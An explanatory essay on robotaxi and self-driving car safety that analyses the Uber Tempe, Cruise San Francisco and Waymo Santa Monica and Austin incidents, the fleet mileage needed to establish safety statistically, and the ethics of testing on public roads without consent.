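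When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h). Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it didn't warn the operator when this pause began. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed if it could still avoid the crash. Otherwise, it would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

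Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed hard braking. But waiting for more information is safe only while there is room to stop, and the car covered about 19 metres during the pause.

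Even without the pause, the car would have reached Herzberg's position at more than 30 mph, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, because the software's limits allowed braking to build up only slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber later allowed, it would have arrived at a little over 20 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 m) away and could have stopped in time using less than half of its permitted braking.

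Volvo's emergency braking system might also have prevented the crash. Uber had it switch off in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system on. The car avoided her in 17, because even late braking gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

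The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by applying full braking two seconds before impact.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. It rarely checked the video of its operators, but its few checks had found 18 of them breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Before Herzberg died, Uber therefore had good reason to doubt its operators, who were the last safeguard.

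Uber stopped all road testing the next day and resumed nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. It put two people in each car again, with a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left the Volvo system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time.

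The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads. It also recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and to include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

### San Francisco: pulling over with a woman under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM). According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car's sensors detected the first collision, but the car slowed only slightly before hitting her a moment later. Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to analyse the crash, concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first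 collision.

The car stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging the woman 20 feet (6 m) beneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent found that the software had incorrectly determined her location, which part of the car had hit her and the car's own location. Fox Business reported that these errors led the car to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a car standing in traffic can cause another collision. It is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it. Suppose that moving off with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane. The car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 1,000. This car had just recorded a person being thrown into its path and could not locate her, so the chance was far higher than that.

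The case also shows how a fallback policy, like the one SOOPER relies on, can be dangerous. Cruise's pull-over routine depended on a correct description of the collision, but it started just after the software got that description wrong.

Regulators learned of the dragging later than they should have. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because the department believed the company had failed to disclose the second movement at a meeting the morning after the crash. A fleet operator that holds the recordings of an accident can delay others from learning from it, including companies whose cars might make the same mistake.

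In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay in place after a collision like this one. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

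Much of the public evidence comes from investigators whom Cruise paid. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), who used the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports to analyse the crash, notes that the Exponent report was published with redactions. The reports' findings are damaging to Cruise, which makes them more believable, but outsiders can't check them as fully as they can check the NTSB's account of the Tempe crash.

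### Santa Monica: quick braking, and whether the car should have been slower

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a queue of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went round its front and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

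Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it touched her. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, quick braking spared her a much worse injury.

But Waymo's comparison concerns how fast a driver reacts once the child appears. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, is also looking at how the car was driving before then. In the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its investigation, NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, because a child could be hidden behind any of the cars in the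 queue.

Waymo's figures suggest that a small difference in speed would have mattered a great deal. Braking with the same force over the same distance removes the same amount of energy, and a car's energy depends on the square of its speed. If the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, the highest speed from which it could have stopped in that distance is

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

A car that began braking at the same point from 15 mph would have stopped before it reached the girl. She had also nearly cleared the car's path, since she came from its left and its right side hit her. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier, a distance that takes 1.6 seconds to cover at 17 mph.

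Five queuing cars take up about 100 feet, so driving past them at 10 mph instead of 17 mph would have added less than three seconds to the trip. No sensor could have detected a child hidden behind an SUV in time, so the only way to prepare for her was to set the car's speed to allow for a child who might be there. The investigators have not yet established how the software took that possibility into account.

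The car's behaviour after the impact compares well with Cruise's. It stopped where it was, and a remote worker called the emergency services. Only later did the worker direct the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. NHTSA is nevertheless examining what happened after the impact too. In September 2026 the NTSB's account was still preliminary and did not give a probable cause.

### Austin: a wrong answer from the person the car asked

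At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had stopped for children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus showing these signals on this type of road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

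An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed before the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a driver behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car handled its uncertainty well until it received the worker's answer. It stayed still and requested help, as recommended in the theory of learning from a mentor, and it was more cautious than the human drivers around it. The preliminary account doesn't explain why the worker's answer was wrong.

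Even a reliable worker's answer shouldn't always settle the matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's own cameras had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 1 time in 100. After a "no", the chance that the signals are active is still

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

The car should then keep waiting, since a wrong decision could kill a child and waiting only causes a delay. If a second worker judged the scene independently and also said no, the chance would fall to about 1 in 1,100. This figure is correct only if the two workers' mistakes are unrelated, which they would not be if both were looking at the same poor image.

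Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo completed for the regulator, the company traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Its cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, the software sometimes wrongly classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

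The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company filed a formal recall in December. It reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Austin's school district counted 19 violations that school year. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the district said that five happened in November and another on 1 December. Some of the November violations may have involved cars without the update, but the December one came two weeks after Waymo said its whole fleet had been updated.

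The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it would. Pausing for a few hours a day would have removed most of this danger while engineers looked for the cause, but Waymo would have lost fares and had fewer encounters to learn from. The 12 January event shows that at least one car was still on the road in Austin during those hours.

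It also involved a different failure from the one in the recall. Software that stops a car from wrongly moving off by itself doesn't prevent a person from giving the car the wrong answer. Forty days earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote workers played near school buses, and what criteria they or the software could use to decide that a car may proceed.

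Another Waymo car illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA said most of the known incidents happened after the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

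### The companies were experimenting, but the cars were not

Each of these cars took the action its software rated best, which is called exploitation in reinforcement learning. None hit or endangered anyone in order to learn something, so a rule against taking risks to gain knowledge would have prevented none of these events. In Tempe, San Francisco and Austin, the software acted on a false description of the scene. Whether the software in Santa Monica gave enough weight to what it couldn't detect is still an open question.

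The danger came from the companies' decisions to test and operate unfinished systems among people. People who believe some risks must never be taken for knowledge, and people who would weigh the risk against the benefit, therefore have to apply their principle to the decision to put a car on the road as well as to the car's individual manoeuvres.

Uber learned very little from much of the risk it took in Tempe. It could have learned nearly as much from each mile with a second person in the car and Volvo's braking system switched on, and it worked that way after the crash. The main drawback would have been fewer miles. The doctors who tested TGN1412 made a similar mistake by not waiting to see how the first man reacted.

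A robotaxi service can't keep a safety driver in every car forever, because its purpose is to operate without one. It can still send new software to a few cars first, much as doctors give a new drug to one volunteer before the others. But a fault that appears only in particular circumstances can go unnoticed in a small release. Waymo's August release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the company knows of no school bus violation caused by the fault before 22 September. Once a fault has spread, every car can repeat it, so it can endanger many more people than one bad human driver could. Software updates also let a company correct thousands of cars in under two weeks, if it has found the right cause.

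### Why a single crash gives no rate

Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles, before the fatal crash. One death is too few to establish that the software killed one person per 560,000 miles, since the usual 95% margin of error runs from about one per 100,000 miles to one per 22 million. Even that range is misleading, because the route was singled out after someone had died on it, and Uber's safer miles elsewhere are left out.

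Investigations also leave out the times a design choice helped. The NTSB examined the one second in which Uber's software held back braking for a real person. It had no count of the times the same pause prevented an emergency stop for a shadow or a plastic bag. The pause may still have been a bad choice, particularly with an inattentive operator, but a fair estimate of its effect would need to count both the necessary stops it delayed and the needless ones it prevented.

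A crash reconstruction is stronger evidence of what happened than of what would have happened with a different system or driver. Volvo, Uber and Waymo each used their own models to estimate the latter, and each had a stake in the result. Uber's simulation is also a weak test of its new software, because its engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

For school buses, the missing figure is how often Waymo cars met one and waited correctly. Nineteen violations would be alarming in 200 encounters, but in 200,000 they might compare well with the record of human drivers, five of whom passed the same bus on 12 January. NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing figure for each car in a letter of December 2025.

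## Fleet records: how much road exposure it takes to know a car is safe

Fleet cars record trips even when nothing goes wrong, so the company that runs them can count encounters that a crash investigation leaves out.

A robotaxi's software normally stays the same while the car is driving. The car logs what its sensors detect and what the software does. Engineers pick out useful events, such as sudden braking, and use them to retrain the software offline. They test the new version in simulation and can then release it to a few cars before the rest. Waymo treats the crash record that follows as a test of whether its acceptance criteria work.

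### Running new software silently

Before new software controls a car, developers can run it in "shadow mode" while a safety driver or the older software drives. The new software receives live sensor data and chooses actions, but the car only logs them. Engineers then study the moments when those choices differed from what the driver or older software did.

Uber could have used this method to study the false alarms that led it to delay emergency braking. Suppose the silent software would have braked hard 400 times in 100,000 miles, 390 of them for shadows or plastic bags. The engineers would have learned how common false alarms were without the car making any needless stops. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, describes a related practice. After a safety driver takes over, developers work out what the car would have done without her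 and whether it would have crashed.

Shadow mode provides information at almost no risk because the silent software's choices don't affect the car. For the same reason, like an open-loop simulation, it can't show how other people would have reacted to those choices. If the software would have merged in front of a van while the driver waited, the log records only that the van kept its speed. Shadow mode also can't show how the software's mistakes would build up. Suppose the software would drift 5 cm to the left every second. After twenty seconds the car would be a metre off course, but the driver keeps it centred, so the log contains only small errors.

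### Where the figure of 275 million miles comes from

Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven.

Suppose a car has a chance F of causing or being involved in a death in each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To reach 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

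(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

With F at 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance is about 3.00 divided by 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover it.

A good car can easily fail this test. One that killed half as many people per mile as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death, and one that killed a tenth as many would have a 74% chance. A fleet that has had a death can still provide the same evidence of safety by driving further, about 435 million miles in total after one death and 578 million after two.

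Other questions require far more driving, as Kalra and Paddock calculated.

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

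Because death counts vary by chance, estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires a count of (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. The figure in the last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove their cars are safe by test driving alone before release, and that simulation and track tests may not remove the remaining doubt. If doubt remains, the final evidence about deaths can come only from using the cars on public roads. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have about three deaths in 275 million miles. If people would otherwise have driven those miles, about three deaths would have happened anyway, so the testing causes extra deaths only if the cars are less safe than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators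 revise as the results come in.

### Waymo's record

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo compares their number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
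|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| An airbag going off | 371 | 66 | 82% | 77–86% |
| An injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% | 69–93% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals come from the standard formula for counts of rare events and treat the human benchmark as exact, so they account for chance variation but not for any error in that benchmark. In September 2026, Waymo extended the record to 270 million miles, again with 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the human benchmark.

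Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons. Their newest peer-reviewed paper, published in 2025 in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The later updates apply much the same method to more miles.

In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the record independently for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met or might have met that standard.

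Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

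Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but only in injury crashes, a narrower category. It also weights its human benchmark toward the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which gives 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues used averages for whole urban areas, including quieter suburbs, which probably made their comparison harder for Waymo.

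### Objections to the human benchmark

Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward to account for the 32% of injury crashes thought to go unreported. That correction is uncertain, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 73%, instead of 82%.

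The average driver is also a low standard, as Jacobs points out, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the present situation, and that nobody has good figures for how far sober drivers travel. That answer is reasonable for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver would want a different comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven ones. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

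Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with low speed limits, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and that crashes at low speeds cause less severe injuries. Weighting by neighbourhood corrects for only part of this difference. The record also contains little about conditions the cars have avoided. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads Waymo has already mapped, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

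Robotaxis often travel empty, so their crashes put fewer people at risk of injury. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) measured this effect across all companies that report driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%.

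Jang's figures measure the severity of crashes, not their frequency, so they don't mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage is an illusion. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty seats can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries either. The case that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on these streets is strong, although the exact percentage depends on the benchmark.

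### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to *Data*, a 2026 article from the Arizona news site Tucson.com. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed the rider. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human benchmark also counts deaths regardless of fault.

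At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. Even if the motorcyclist's death were the only one in Waymo's record, a fleet with the human death rate would have one death or none over that distance about one time in five.

The choice of benchmark also affects the death-free distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and at 1.34, the distance drops to 224 million miles. These rates include motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. They also divide deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, while a company's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. In Waymo's example, which covers all police-reported crashes in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes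 involve more than one vehicle.

Other evidence suggests that deaths will be rarer. Waymo's cars had three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 50. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo was testing its own product, and it used only crashes that human drivers had caused, so the test couldn't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

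If Waymo's cars really reduce deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would give them an 87% chance of demonstrating a death rate below the 2013 benchmark. Waymo said in June 2026 that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would need about another year and a half to reach 580 million miles.

### How far old miles count after an update

By then Waymo will probably be using different software. Its totals combine every version that has driven without a human driver, because each version alone has too few crashes. Waymo adds that recent miles make up much of the total, since the fleet has grown fast. But at 4 million miles a week, a single version would have to stay in service for 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles.

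Injury crashes can reveal a bad update sooner. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate from 0.71 to 1.42 injury crashes per million miles. The company would need about 11 million miles on the new version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The whole fleet would drive that far in nearly three weeks and have about eight extra injury crashes. If only a tenth of the cars had the update, detection would take more than half a year, with about the same number of extra crashes. Releasing software in stages therefore prevents harm mainly when engineers spot the fault in individual events before the rise in the crash rate is detectable.

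Insurers face a similar problem when they have to set a price for a fleet with new software or in a new city. A standard actuarial formula gives the new record a weight of n/(n + k), where n is the number of miles since the change, and k is larger the less such changes usually matter. Suppose k is 20 million miles, and an updated fleet has ten injury crashes in its first 10 million. The new record gets a weight of one third, and the estimate is

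⅓ × 1.00 + ⅔ × 0.71 ≈ 0.81 injury crashes per million miles

Choosing k is difficult. A small correction to a map hardly affects the value of old miles, but a new system for predicting pedestrians could make many of them irrelevant.

### What other companies disclose

Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Zoox, another robotaxi developer, had ten crashes that met or might have met the police-reporting standard between 2021 and 2024. Its crash rate would be much worse than that of human drivers if it had driven one million miles, but much better if it had driven ten million.

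Crash reports are hard to compare because companies fill them in differently. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 reports for "None" therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

Tesla accounts for most federal reports of crashes with driver-assistance systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. A human driver has to supervise these systems, so their record is weak evidence about the safety of driverless cars.

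On 3 September 2026 Tesla began offering rides in Austin in its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel, mirrors or brake pedal. The next day NHTSA began investigating whether the car complies with federal rules, as NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reported. American manufacturers certify their own cars without prior government approval. RAND had pointed out that the federal standards require controls that a driverless car doesn't need, so the Cybercab could break a rule without being dangerous. Even if it complies with every rule, only crash and mileage records could show how safely it drives.

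### Whether to wait for a better car

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars can cause more deaths than it prevents. They compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled. Waymo cites this research to explain why it doesn't wait for the technology to mature fully.

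Suppose, with invented figures, that self-driving cars take over miles on which human drivers would cause 4,000 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer save 400 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer save 3,600. Developers who wait need ten years to reach 90%, while those who release now get there in six because they learn from the road. Over the ten years, early release saves

6 × 400 + 4 × 3,600 = 16,800 lives

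This calculation assumes that the first cars really are 10% safer. Nobody could confirm that from deaths beforehand, because it would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Regulators would have to rely on injuries and simulation instead.

It also assumes that the cars keep improving and that the public keeps accepting them. Waymo's school bus fault came from an update, so new software can be worse in some situations. Teoh and colleagues note that the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down two companies' programmes. Suppose a similar crash leads to a ban after six years, and the 90% safer cars arrive in year fifteen instead of year ten. Early release then saves 2,400 lives, but the delay leads to 18,000 additional deaths.

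Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. If deaths inside cars fell from 3,000 to 2,000 while pedestrian deaths rose from 1,000 to 1,600, the total would be 10% lower, but 600 more pedestrians would die. Waymo's record shows the opposite, with a larger reduction for pedestrians than for injury crashes overall. Outsiders can't check this for companies that don't publish their mileage.

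The 275-million-mile calculation is also too optimistic, because it treats every mile as a separate trial with the same risk, when every car in a fleet can repeat the same fault. Suppose a fault makes cars misread a traffic signal that a city uses only during power cuts. The fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles without encountering that signal, and then hundreds of cars could misread it in one evening.

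A fleet operator that finds a fault can stop every car at once. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. According to *Data*, NHTSA's records contained no Waymo incident related to freeway construction in Phoenix. A company can pause service this early only if it notices the fault before anyone is hurt.

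## Surveys and consent rules: who accepts risk for the sake of knowledge

Fleet records can show how much risk self-driving cars add or remove, but not whether a company may expose people to risk in order to learn. Doctors have had written rules on that question for decades. The best known are in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, a set of principles for medical research adopted in 1964 and last revised in October 2024. Its central rule is that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of participants.

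### Consent and independent review in medicine

The Declaration allows researchers to expose people to risk if the importance of the study outweighs the risks and burdens to them. The researchers also need informed consent, so they must explain the study's aims, methods, risks and possible benefits. Anyone can refuse, or withdraw later, without losing their ordinary care. An ethics committee independent of the researchers must approve the plan before the study begins, and can suspend the study once it is under way.

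A patient can therefore refuse a risk that the committee considered reasonable, and the committee can forbid a risk that a desperate patient would accept. The arithmetic of testing a new treatment doesn't settle whether the first patient may bear an expected loss so that later patients gain. Consent partly answers this question, because a doctor hasn't simply used a patient who understands that arrangement and agrees to it.

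Ethics review and consent can both fail to protect participants. An ethics committee had approved the TGN1412 trial, and all six men who fell ill had consented. In the Boston ECMO trial, doctors asked parents for consent only after assigning their baby to ECMO, so the parents of babies on conventional care didn't know their children were in a trial.

### Whether road testing is research on people

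Robotaxi passengers accept the company's terms before they ride, but pedestrians who cross in front of the same cars have not agreed to anything, and they can avoid the cars only by staying off the streets where they operate.

Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mutual Benefit* that companies testing cars on public roads are in effect experimenting on everyone the cars encounter. They start from the Common Rule, the American regulation for federally funded research on people, which defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Road testing fits that definition, but they acknowledge that the rule doesn't legally apply to most of it because the companies don't use federal money.

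Whether a test needs ethics review can therefore depend more on who runs it than on how dangerous it is. The Virginia Tech Institutional Review Board (2023), a university ethics committee, approved a study of how people and automated driving systems could work together. A company can test a car on the same roads without asking an ethics committee.

A company testing self-driving cars could not get signed consent from every pedestrian. Goedicke and colleagues suggest borrowing from the American rules for research in emergency medicine, where the patient may be unconscious. Under those rules, a review board can waive individual consent if the researchers consult the community beforehand and publish the results afterwards, among other safeguards. For road tests, they think approval by public authorities could serve much of the same purpose, provided companies give those authorities enough data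 to make an informed decision.

Goedicke and colleagues also want companies to share data with each other and with the public, so that competitors don't expose more people to a danger one developer already knows about. The public bears the risk of testing while the companies get most of the knowledge. Sharing data would make testing fairer and probably safer, but it wouldn't let anyone refuse to take part, and Goedicke and colleagues call it an imperfect substitute for consent.

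In *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Hepner (2023) say that testers should at least alert people that they are the subjects of an experiment. A warning would help pedestrians who can take another street, but it would do little for those who live on the test route.

Independent review is easier to transfer from medicine to self-driving cars than consent is. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process* describes a staged approval process that David Danks and Alex John London proposed in 2017. Developers would start in simulation and move on to tests around people only if the system performed acceptably. Before the crash in Tempe, a reviewer under such a scheme could have asked Uber why it had removed the second person from each test car.

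Deaths alone don't halt a drug trial. In the British ECMO trial, the monitoring committee acted on the difference in deaths between the two groups, not on the total. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes an author who finds it odd that companies keep testing cars after deaths that, in the author's view, would surely have halted a drug trial. The more useful contrast is that a company testing cars usually judges its own results, while the ECMO committee was independent.

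### The reply that every driver imposes risk

Defenders of road testing answer that nobody consents to ordinary traffic either. More people die in vehicle collisions each year than from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis or diarrhoea, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016). Governments manage that risk with driving licences, compulsory insurance and liability for damage. They also let learners drive among pedestrians who never agreed to it, as long as an experienced driver sits beside the learner.

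jefftk (2019), in *Experiments and Consent*, a blog post written after an objection to Uber's road tests, adds that informed consent is the custom in medicine and universities but not in most other fields. Online companies, for example, experiment on their users constantly. Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, from an American free-market think tank, makes a case for keeping the rules largely permissive, since developers need real roads to validate a prototype.

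The comparison with online companies is weak because a badly designed web page rarely injures anyone. Ethics committees also relax the consent rules when the risk is low. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), researchers placed robotic rubbish bins controlled by hidden operators in a public area. Cornell University's ethics committee found that the risk was minimal and waived parts of the consent procedure. The researchers recorded participants' spoken consent and didn't ask passers-by for theirs.

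Learner drivers are a better comparison. American research rules treat a risk as minimal if it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily meet in daily life, which include traffic. A test car with an attentive safety driver might meet that standard, but the car in Tempe, whose operator was distracted, plainly didn't. So the reply can justify road tests whose safeguards keep the added risk close to zero, but someone outside the company has to check that the safeguards achieve this.

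Liability may not give companies a strong enough reason to be careful. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that settling a few lawsuits can cost a company less than a safer design. Suppose a better sensor would cost a company $50 million across its fleet and prevent two deaths, each of which would cost $10 million to settle. The company would save $30 million by leaving the sensor out.

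The law professor William Widen, who took part in the same discussion, objects most to releasing cars that are less safe than human drivers in the hope that they will improve. He thinks this looks a lot like using people on the highways as guinea pigs. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe the practice as transferring risk from future road users to present ones, and they ask how much to discount benefits that are distant and may never arrive.

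Suppose early release causes two extra deaths this year and, if it succeeds, saves 20 lives ten years from now. The expected number of lives saved equals or exceeds the number of deaths only if the chance of success is at least 10%. If planners discount later lives by 3% a year, the 20 lives count as about 15, and the required chance rises to about 13%. Whatever discount rate planners use, the two people who die this year do not benefit.

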